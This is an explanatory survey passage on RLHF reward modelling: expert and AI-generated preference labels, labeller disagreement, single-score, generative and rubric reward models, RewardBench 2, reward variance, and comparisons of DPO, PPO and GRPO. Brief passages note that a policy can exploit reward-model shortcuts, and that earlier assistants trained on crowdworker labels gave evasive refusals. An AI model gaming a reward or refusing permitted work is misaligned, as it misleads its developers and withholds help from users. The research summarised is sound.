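As models began to write longer programs and answer harder scientific questions, ordinary crowdworkers became less able to judge their answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA recruited people with science degrees, software engineering experience or fluency in the relevant language. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labelled about 40,000 pairs of responses. Starting from Llama 3.3 70B, the best reward model trained on the new data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench. Training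 on the earlier HelpSteer2 comparisons gave 77.3%.

NVIDIA also used its reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which started at 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts where a language model judges the responses. RLHF raised the score to 80.7 with NVIDIA's previous reward model and to 87.0 with one trained on the new English data. A reward model trained only on the multilingual data had the highest RM-Bench score, but using it for RLHF raised the Arena Hard score only to 69.8.

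Expert labellers did not always judge responses by the same criteria as a benchmark. The reward model trained only on programming comparisons scored only 54.8% on the coding part of another benchmark, JudgeBench. NVIDIA had told its labellers to consider comments and coding style, while JudgeBench measures only whether the program works.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, took the opposite approach to quantity. The Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and used people and language models together to decide which to trust:

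1. People checked a small set of comparisons, using search engines, running code and consulting language models, but making the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against the human labels to find its mistakes.
3. They searched the unchecked data for comparisons similar to those mistakes.
4. Several language models labelled these, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The cycle ran eight times and covered about 1 million pairs.
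5. For the remaining tens of millions, the researchers kept most pairs whose existing label agreed with their reward models and sent doubtful ones to the language models.

This left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

Quantity alone contributed almost nothing. In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve on the reward model trained on the initial set. Training on just 290,000 checked comparisons was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Reversing the labels of the discarded pairs and adding them back raised the final average from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels must have been the wrong way round.

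Liu and colleagues also tested what made the human checking work, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0. When labellers saw only the conversation and the two answers, the gain was 0.4 points, which is too small to mean much because the subsets of data used in the test already differed by up to 0.6 points. Adding notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other tools raised it to 3.2. Most of the gain came from giving labellers a way to find out which answer was right.

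### Labels from language models

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some human labellers with a model and a short list of written principles. It began with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful. Given prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, this model criticised and revised each of its answers according to a principle. A model fine-tuned on the revised answers then wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. Those choices became the comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

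Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. But part of this advantage arose because the goal had changed. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive refusals, whereas the new method was meant to produce an assistant that explained its objections. Anthropic also told the crowdworkers who compared the assistants to prefer the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. The result shows that AI feedback can teach a rule that people can write down, and that the rule can be changed without new human labels.

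The list of rules can be very short. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested the general principle of doing what is best for humanity. An assistant trained with this principle and human data on helpfulness was nearly as harmless as one trained with the detailed list.

UltraFeedback, an open dataset released in 2023, extended AI feedback to general helpfulness by having GPT-4 rate answers. It and similar datasets became a common starting point for teams without a labelling budget, because AI labels are cheap. An average comparison in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset is about 6,000 characters long, or roughly 1,500 tokens. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, a model can read it for about half a cent, while NVIDIA paid three to five people to do so. Using AI labels can carry a legal risk, because the terms of several AI companies forbid using their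 models' outputs to build competing models.

Reward models trained on such data can do well. In the comparison by Wang, Dong and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4-generated data scored 90.8 on RewardBench, above the 88.8 of the 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. It scored lower on hard chat, 76.8 against 80.3, although that category should favour reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that GPT-4 decided some of the correct answers there.

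Judging models also add their own biases to the data. GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Language models can also be swayed by which answer comes first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites earlier work that measured this position bias at between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude. Human labellers in the same project chose the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Randomising the order, as Skywork AI did, turns position bias into ordinary noise, but it doesn't reduce a bias towards a familiar style, which is the same in either order.

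Skywork AI's experiments give the most direct evidence on where AI labels fall short. Filtering comparisons with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples with human labels improved it by 0.9 points more than using them unaided. These language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better judges. Still, a judge needs to know both which answer is correct and what people want, and human examples supply some of the latter.

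Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. In 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models available for the task.

### When labellers disagree

Labeller agreement limits how accurate a reward model can appear. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, a perfect reward model would match a randomly chosen labeller 84% of the time. But if the labellers all agreed on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, which would also give 73% agreement, a perfect reward model would match a labeller only 73% of the time.

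Every other mixture gives a ceiling between these two values. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72%, so they could have improved by between 1 and 12 points. Determining which mixture is correct would take many labels for each pair.

Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted only 63% of labellers' choices on Meta's own test data, but this average hides the variation between clear and close cases. The model was right on 81% of pairs in which the labeller had called one answer significantly better, and on 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". *Llama 2* argues that the clear cases matter most for improving the policy.

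Better instructions or more labels can reduce disagreement caused by carelessness. But when people disagree because they want different things, a single reward loses information however many labels are collected. Suppose that 60% of people strongly prefer short answers, with a reward difference of 2, and 40% prefer long answers just as strongly. Each person then picks the length they prefer 88% of the time. Overall, the short answer wins 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 12%, or about 58% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.31, a mild preference for short answers that none of these people hold.

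Training then exaggerates it. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL weight is 0.1, the best policy gives the short answer 96% of the time, so four people in ten nearly always get the answer they strongly dislike. Developers can't detect the problem from the data either, because a near-tie between two opposed groups looks the same as one between people who barely care. Quality control can make the problem worse. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 discard samples on which labellers remain far apart, so pairs that divide people are among the first to be removed.

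Combining preference data collected under different standards can make a reward model less accurate. Anthropic found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, though mixing the two kinds of data caused fewer problems for larger models. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. NVIDIA's English and multilingual labellers came from different companies and judged different prompts, and the reward models trained on their choices treated response length differently. A reward model trained on all the data scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.9% for the English one and 82.4% for the multilingual one.

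One alternative is to keep several scores for each answer and choose among them later. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's separate ratings, such as correctness and verbosity, to define different targets, and tests how well a model selects the answer that suits each target. This approach helps only with differences that the dataset records.

Public preference datasets often omit even an identifier for each labeller, and rarely record workload, breaks or what the person had read beforehand. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews research showing that labellers' beliefs and identities affect what they call toxic, and that language datasets tend to reflect the views of younger, Western, university-educated people. It suggests that stress during the work could also shift many labellers' choices in the same direction, which averaging wouldn't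 correct, but it has no data to test this.

The companies with the most preference data disclose the least about it. Meta described its comparisons for Llama 2 in detail, but Wang, Dong and colleagues report that it initially disclosed little more about its Llama 3 data than a total of 10 million examples for fine-tuning and preference training combined. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

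## How have reward models changed, and does a more accurate one produce a better language model?

InstructGPT's reward model took a prompt and an answer and returned one number with no explanation. Some later designs return several numbers, and others write out reasons or check an answer against a checklist before scoring it. Developers usually rank reward models by how often they pick the better answer. That accuracy predicts well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n sampling, but it predicts much less reliably how well the model will train a policy.

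### One score or several

In the original design, the language model processes the prompt and the answer and produces a list of several thousand numbers at the last token. The added output layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y),$$

where h is the list of numbers and w the list of weights. This is cheap, because the model reads the answer once and writes nothing. But w starts out random, as Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, so the comparisons have to teach the model what scoring is as well as which answers deserve a high score.

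*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) put a written instruction to judge the answer before each example given to the reward model. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 73.0% on a cleaned version of Anthropic's comparisons, but only from 67.2% to 69.2% on another dataset.

Meta trained Llama 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. During reinforcement learning, it used the safety score for risky prompts and for any answer that scored very low on safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, so specialising gained less than 2 points. The difference was larger on the helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The margin term in Meta's loss helped mostly on pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart.

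Other designs score several attributes separately. The output layer returns a score for each attribute, such as correctness or verbosity, and training fits these scores to human ratings. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for correctness and −0.2 for verbosity. An answer that scores 4 for correctness and 3 for verbosity gets a reward of 2.6, and a shorter one that scores 3 and 1 gets 2.2. Changing the verbosity weight to −0.5 puts the shorter answer ahead, 1.9 to 1.7, without any new labels. Someone has to choose the weights, although in ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, a small extra network sets them for each prompt.

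### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model writes its judgement as text. The Chinese company DeepSeek built one called DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Given a prompt and any number of answers, it works as follows:

1. It writes a set of principles for judging answers to this particular prompt.
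2. It writes a critique of each answer based on those principles.
3. It ends with a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, which a program extracts from the text.

Training has two stages. In the first, existing models write many judgements of answers whose ranking is known. The researchers discard the judgements that reach the wrong verdict, along with prompts that the model always gets right, and fine-tune on the rest. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the best answer gets the highest score and −1 when it doesn't. The training data doesn't specify the principles, so the model learns to write ones that lead to correct verdicts.

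A single-score model gives the same answer the same score every time. A generative one can write a new judgement on each attempt, which allows developers to buy accuracy with computation. If two answers both get 7 on the first attempt, three more attempts might bring their totals to 30 and 28. Liu and colleagues added up scores in this way and also trained a second model to discard the less reliable half of the judgements. These are the average scores across four sets of reward model tests:

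| Reward model | 1 judgement | 8 judgements | 32 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as a judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| Model that writes a critique, then scores with an output layer | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, discarding unreliable judgements | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

The critique-then-score model gained little because its scores barely changed even when its critiques changed. On RewardBench, one of the four tests, 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM did about as well as one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model trained the same way.

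The older single-score design still did better on questions with checkable answers. A single-score model with the same base as DeepSeek-GRM and compatible training data scored 66.7 on them, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 even with 32 filtered judgements. DeepSeek-GRM made up for this on other tests, especially the broad RMB test, where it scored 69.0 with a single judgement and the single-score model scored 57.9. All these results measure how well the reward models judge answers, and Liu and colleagues left using DeepSeek-GRM to train a policy for future work.

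### Rubrics

DeepSeek-GRM makes up its criteria as it goes. A rubric fixes them beforehand, as a list of things that a good answer to one particular prompt should contain, and a judge model checks the answer against the list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

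where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. With only one criterion, such as a correct final answer, this becomes a verifiable reward, the kind that developers use for mathematics and code.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first 4 hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 units, but the recommended dose is only about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential items (using the right formula and recommending about 150 units), three important ones, one optional one, and one "pitfall" about the risk of overcorrection. In the experiments, each essential item had a weight of 1.0, each important one 0.7, the optional one 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets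 every other criterion therefore gets 4.3/5.3, or 81%, though a doctor would probably give it much less.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, perhaps because a judge can treat one serious mistake as decisive.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt, so it needs no value function. The test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In one experiment they held out 1,000 of its prompts and trained on 3,500 others:

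| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric and a reference answer each helped by roughly 8 points, and using a reference answer to write the rubric added another 4. Rubrics written by a model were as good as the doctors' own. The importance weights made little difference, with a score of 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them. Writing a rubric for each prompt worked better than applying a generic list to every prompt.

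Training with rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to training with unguided ratings, but HealthBench favours this method because it also grades answers with rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions graded without rubrics, the largest relative improvement was 7%, so only a small part of the advantage carried over.

A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones beats using either alone. Rubrics can also penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, which a check of the final answer would miss. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from subject specialists to rubrics for training agents. *Rubric Curriculum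 RL* (2026) tries to exploit the gap between producing a good answer and recognising one.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

The standard test of a reward model is whether it scores the better of two answers higher. *RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was the first widely used collection of pairs of answers for this test, covering ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs contain working and buggy versions of the same program. Others contain a refusal and a compliant answer to a request that a model should or shouldn't refuse. Random guessing gets 50%. Starling-RM-34B ranked first at launch, according to Ai2's announcement. Within about a year, the best reward models scored above 90%.

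Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The six tasks are:

- **Factuality:** choosing the answer without factual errors.
- **Precise instruction following:** checking a strict condition, such as avoiding the letter u.
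- **Mathematics:** choosing the correct solution.
- **Safety:** telling whether a model should comply or refuse.
- **Focus:** choosing the answer that addresses the question.
- **Ties:** treating equally good answers alike. "Red" and "green" are both colours of the rainbow, so a reward model should score both above any wrong answer, with a larger gap between right and wrong than among the right ones.

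Leading reward models scored 20 points or more below their results on the original. The ranking in the paper, which covers models up to 2025, includes:

| Task | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | LMUnit, 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
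| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The leader is a small single-score model that Skywork AI trained on 26 million filtered comparisons. It beat much larger general-purpose models acting as judges, except in areas such as mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was 12 points ahead. A judge must be able to tell whether a solution is right, and comparisons alone don't supply that ability. Malik and colleagues found the same when they trained their own reward models. On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5, which is strong in that subject, beat 70-billion-parameter models based on Llama.

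### When higher accuracy does not help

Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it works in practice. For best-of-n, they used Tülu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned model from Ai2, to generate 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected among those answers. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) likewise found that reward models with higher scores on its test gave larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics.

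The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows six of the reward models. Its last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within each column.

| Reward model's base and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
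| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tülu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, deliberately spoiled labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, deliberately spoiled labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest accuracy score was the best at choosing among 16 answers but almost useless for training. Another reward model, which scored 23 points lower, improved the policy by 6 points. Accuracy still mattered at the low end, where a bad enough reward model ruined the policy. But among reward models that matched the policy, scores from about 50 to 69 led to nearly the same result.

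To match the policy, the reward model had to start from the same family of fine-tuned models, and its training prompts had to resemble those used in PPO. Sharing a base model, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B do, wasn't enough. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model. Their experiment covers only one policy and measures test scores instead of human preferences, so the threshold of about 50 may not hold elsewhere.

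Other results also suggest that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after RLHF. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project, the reward model with the highest RM-Bench score was not the best one for training.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

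Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the best answer even if the reward model gives that answer 0.51 and the others 0.50. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps, because an update changes an answer's probability according to how far its reward is from the average. If the rewards are nearly equal, the probabilities barely change.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem. They define the reward variance of a prompt as the average squared distance between the reward of an answer and the mean reward, over answers sampled from the policy:

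$$\mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r\,)^2\big].$$

They prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound 10 times higher. The result holds however accurate the reward model is, and for any measure of reward, including the true quality of the answers.

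Suppose a policy gives a good, middling or poor answer with equal probability, and writes gibberish one time in a million. Two reward models score its answers from 0 to 1. The more accurate one ranks everything correctly but uses nearly the whole scale to separate gibberish from real answers. The less accurate one ranks the poor answer above the middling one.

| | Precise reward model | Rough reward model |
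|---|---|---|
| Scores (good, middling, poor, gibberish) | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0 | 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the good answer after one update | 33.4% | 37.1% |
| The same after unlimited training with λ = 0.1 | 37% | 98% |

The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number per answer. With a step size of 1 and no KL penalty, an update raises each number by the answer's probability times how far its reward is above the average. The good answer's number rises by ⅓ × 0.01, or about 0.003, under the precise reward model and by ⅓ × 0.33, or about 0.11, under the rough one.

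The last row comes from the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty. The gaps between the precise model's scores are so small that moving far from the reference policy would add less reward than penalty, so the policy stays close to it however long training lasts. Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix this example, but with a real reward model it would also magnify the errors in the scores.

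Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. They used ArmoRM's scores as the gold reward, the measure of what is really wanted. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share that came from the policy's own answers from 0% to 100%. They also made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the reward models on the same scale.

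The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

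The reward model trained entirely on the policy's own answers had the lowest accuracy on the standard answers (63%), so a benchmark would have ranked it last. It also had the highest variance and, among the five, the highest accuracy on answers the policy wrote. These results are another reason to collect fresh comparisons, and they may also explain part of the PPO results in *RewardBench 2*, since a reward model that separates one policy's answers well may give nearly equal scores to another policy's answers.

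High variance isn't enough by itself. In a further experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most but not the gold reward, because it was often wrong. In longer runs, imperfect reward models also stopped helping sooner than the gold reward did.

### What reward models learn instead

A reward model can do well on its training data by learning clues that happen to go with people's choices. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these clues in two datasets in which people had chatted with language models and picked the replies they liked. They trained 25 copies of a reward model on each dataset, leaving out different users each time, so that every comparison was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from 5. The memorisation of a comparison is the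 difference between the two groups:

$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{in training data}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{left out}).$$

If the reward models trained on a comparison give the preferred answer a 90% chance and the others give it 40%, the comparison's memorisation score is 0.5. Most comparisons scored low because the reward models got them right whether or not they had trained on them. The researchers then used 84 automatically labelled features of each answer, and information about the users and models, to predict which comparisons scored high.

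In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 chat models, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written the answers. The reward models had learned to recognise and favour the style of popular chat models. When a user preferred an answer from an unpopular model, the reward models usually predicted that preference correctly only if they had seen that comparison. In the other dataset, they did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Those people wrote English as well as the other users and asked about similar topics, but nearly all of them came from a second round of recruitment.

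The reward models also relied on the simple rules that longer answers are better than short ones and that complying is better than refusing, which are right most of the time. In PRISM, the comparisons that needed the most memorisation were often ones where the user preferred a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. The reward models fell back on the rules for new comparisons, and a policy can exploit this during training.

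Verhoeven and colleagues found that the strength of the user's preference strongly predicted memorisation, with the clearest preferences memorised most. This was unexpected, because a reward model should need to memorise only the difficult comparisons. They suggest that training can always lower the loss a little by widening the gap between the two responses' scores, even on pairs the model already gets right. For PRISM, part of the effect may come from their set-up, which included the strength of preference in the loss, but the same pattern appeared in the other dataset, where the loss did not include it.

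These reward models had only about a billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The analysis is correlational, but Malik and colleagues found a similar bias in another way. In their study, reward models ranked answers from the language model they were built on somewhat higher than other reward models did. If a benchmark's answers come from the same few models as the training data, some of these habits would count as accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on user groups and language models absent from the training data.

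Other researchers have tried to remove the shortcuts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for them by altering the answers in RewardBench 2 and checking whether the verdicts change, and *DynaCF* (2026) tries to reduce them during training. Hong and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with unfamiliar answers to the output layer. Because the score is w · h, training can widen the gap between two answers by making the numbers in h larger, which produces extreme scores. To discourage these, they add a penalty whenever the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's harder tasks by more than 5%. A policy trained with the new reward model also had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers, and its answers were 40% shorter.

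## How much of the gain is due to the training algorithm or the size of the model?

From 2023 onwards, researchers proposed dozens of replacements for PPO. Developers adopted some of them while also changing their data, reward models and base models, so it is hard to tell which change improved the final model. Several groups have therefore changed one part at a time. In the broadest of these experiments, switching algorithms moved the average score by about one point, while better preference data moved it by about four. Other experiments found larger differences between algorithms, but much of the difference comes from whether a model trains on its own current answers or on a fixed set of answers.

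### Direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best policy π* is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/λ) and divided by the total Z. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula around and asked which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

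$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x).$$

The first term needs only the probabilities that two language models give to the answer. The second contains Z, which nobody can compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so λ ln Z(x) appears in both and cancels. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy π in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

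$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, except that the scores come from the policy's own probabilities. Suppose training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's. With λ = 0.1, the implied reward difference is 0.1 × 2 ln 2, or 0.14, which gives a predicted 53% chance that a judge picks the preferred answer. For a predicted chance of 73%, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is about 5% per token over 200 tokens.

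DPO needs two models, the policy and the frozen reference policy, while PPO needs four. It also doesn't generate text during training, and generating text is the slow part of PPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

DPO's disadvantage is that nothing scores the answers the policy moves towards. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference policy gives A and B a 50% probability each and never gives C, and the only comparison in the data says that A beats B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever B's probability is zero, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time fits the data perfectly. PPO would not produce this policy, because it measures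 the KL penalty on the policy's own answers and the penalty for C would be infinite.

A real language model gives every answer some probability, but the problem remains for answers that the data doesn't cover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a theorem on how much coverage each approach needs to guarantee finding the best policy. DPO needs comparisons that cover the answers of every policy it might reach, while methods that sample new answers need coverage only of the best policy's answers.

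### Removing the value function

Other researchers kept reinforcement learning and simplified PPO. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses a simpler baseline b in place of the value function's estimate and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y|x),$$

where r includes the KL penalty and ∇ ln π(y|x) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The baseline can be the average reward so far in training. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. If four answers earn 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, which is 3, usually divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping. This removes a model that, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is typically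 as large as the policy.

PPO's designers wanted to prevent large, damaging updates, which are common when a robot starts from random behaviour. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fine-tuned language model rarely has this problem. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it did no harm. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 68% for PPO and 67% for DPO.

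In the same experiment, on dialogue with Llama 7B, RLOO scored 64%, DPO 62% and PPO 32%. But PPO's replies averaged about 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. That PPO run had probably gone wrong, so its low score is weak evidence about the algorithm.

PPO is easy to get wrong. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems. The fine-tuned model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts, and a basic version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%. These settings moved the score by 26 points with the same algorithm, so a comparison between two algorithms can easily measure how well each was tuned.

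Recent direct comparisons of PPO and GRPO have found small differences. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports rewards of 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO after training a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. In *AgentArk* (2026), PPO performed slightly better in most settings but required more computation.

### Changing one part at a time

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the broadest comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and tested each result on 11 benchmarks:

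| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 |
| DPO, median of 14 preference datasets | 57.2 |
| DPO, best dataset (UltraFeedback) | 61.0 |
| PPO on the same data | 62.2 |
| PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of 13 billion | 62.8 |
| The same, with more prompts about mathematics and code | 62.4 |

Replacing a middling dataset with the best one raised the score by 3.8 points, while preference training on three of the 14 datasets made the model worse. Quantity mattered little, as HelpSteer's 9,000 comparisons did as well as Anthropic's 159,000. UltraFeedback exists in two versions with the same answers, one using GPT-4's overall rating and the other averaging its ratings of separate qualities. The averaged version scored 0.7 points higher.

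That equals PPO's average advantage over DPO across the five datasets on which Ivison and colleagues compared them. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, perhaps because its models wrote out their reasoning more often. It was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage on safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which volunteers often prefer toxic answers.

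The larger reward model was much better at choosing among 16 answers but improved the PPO policy by only 0.6 points, mostly in school mathematics. Extra prompts didn't help overall, except when they closely matched the test. Training on GSM8K prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%.

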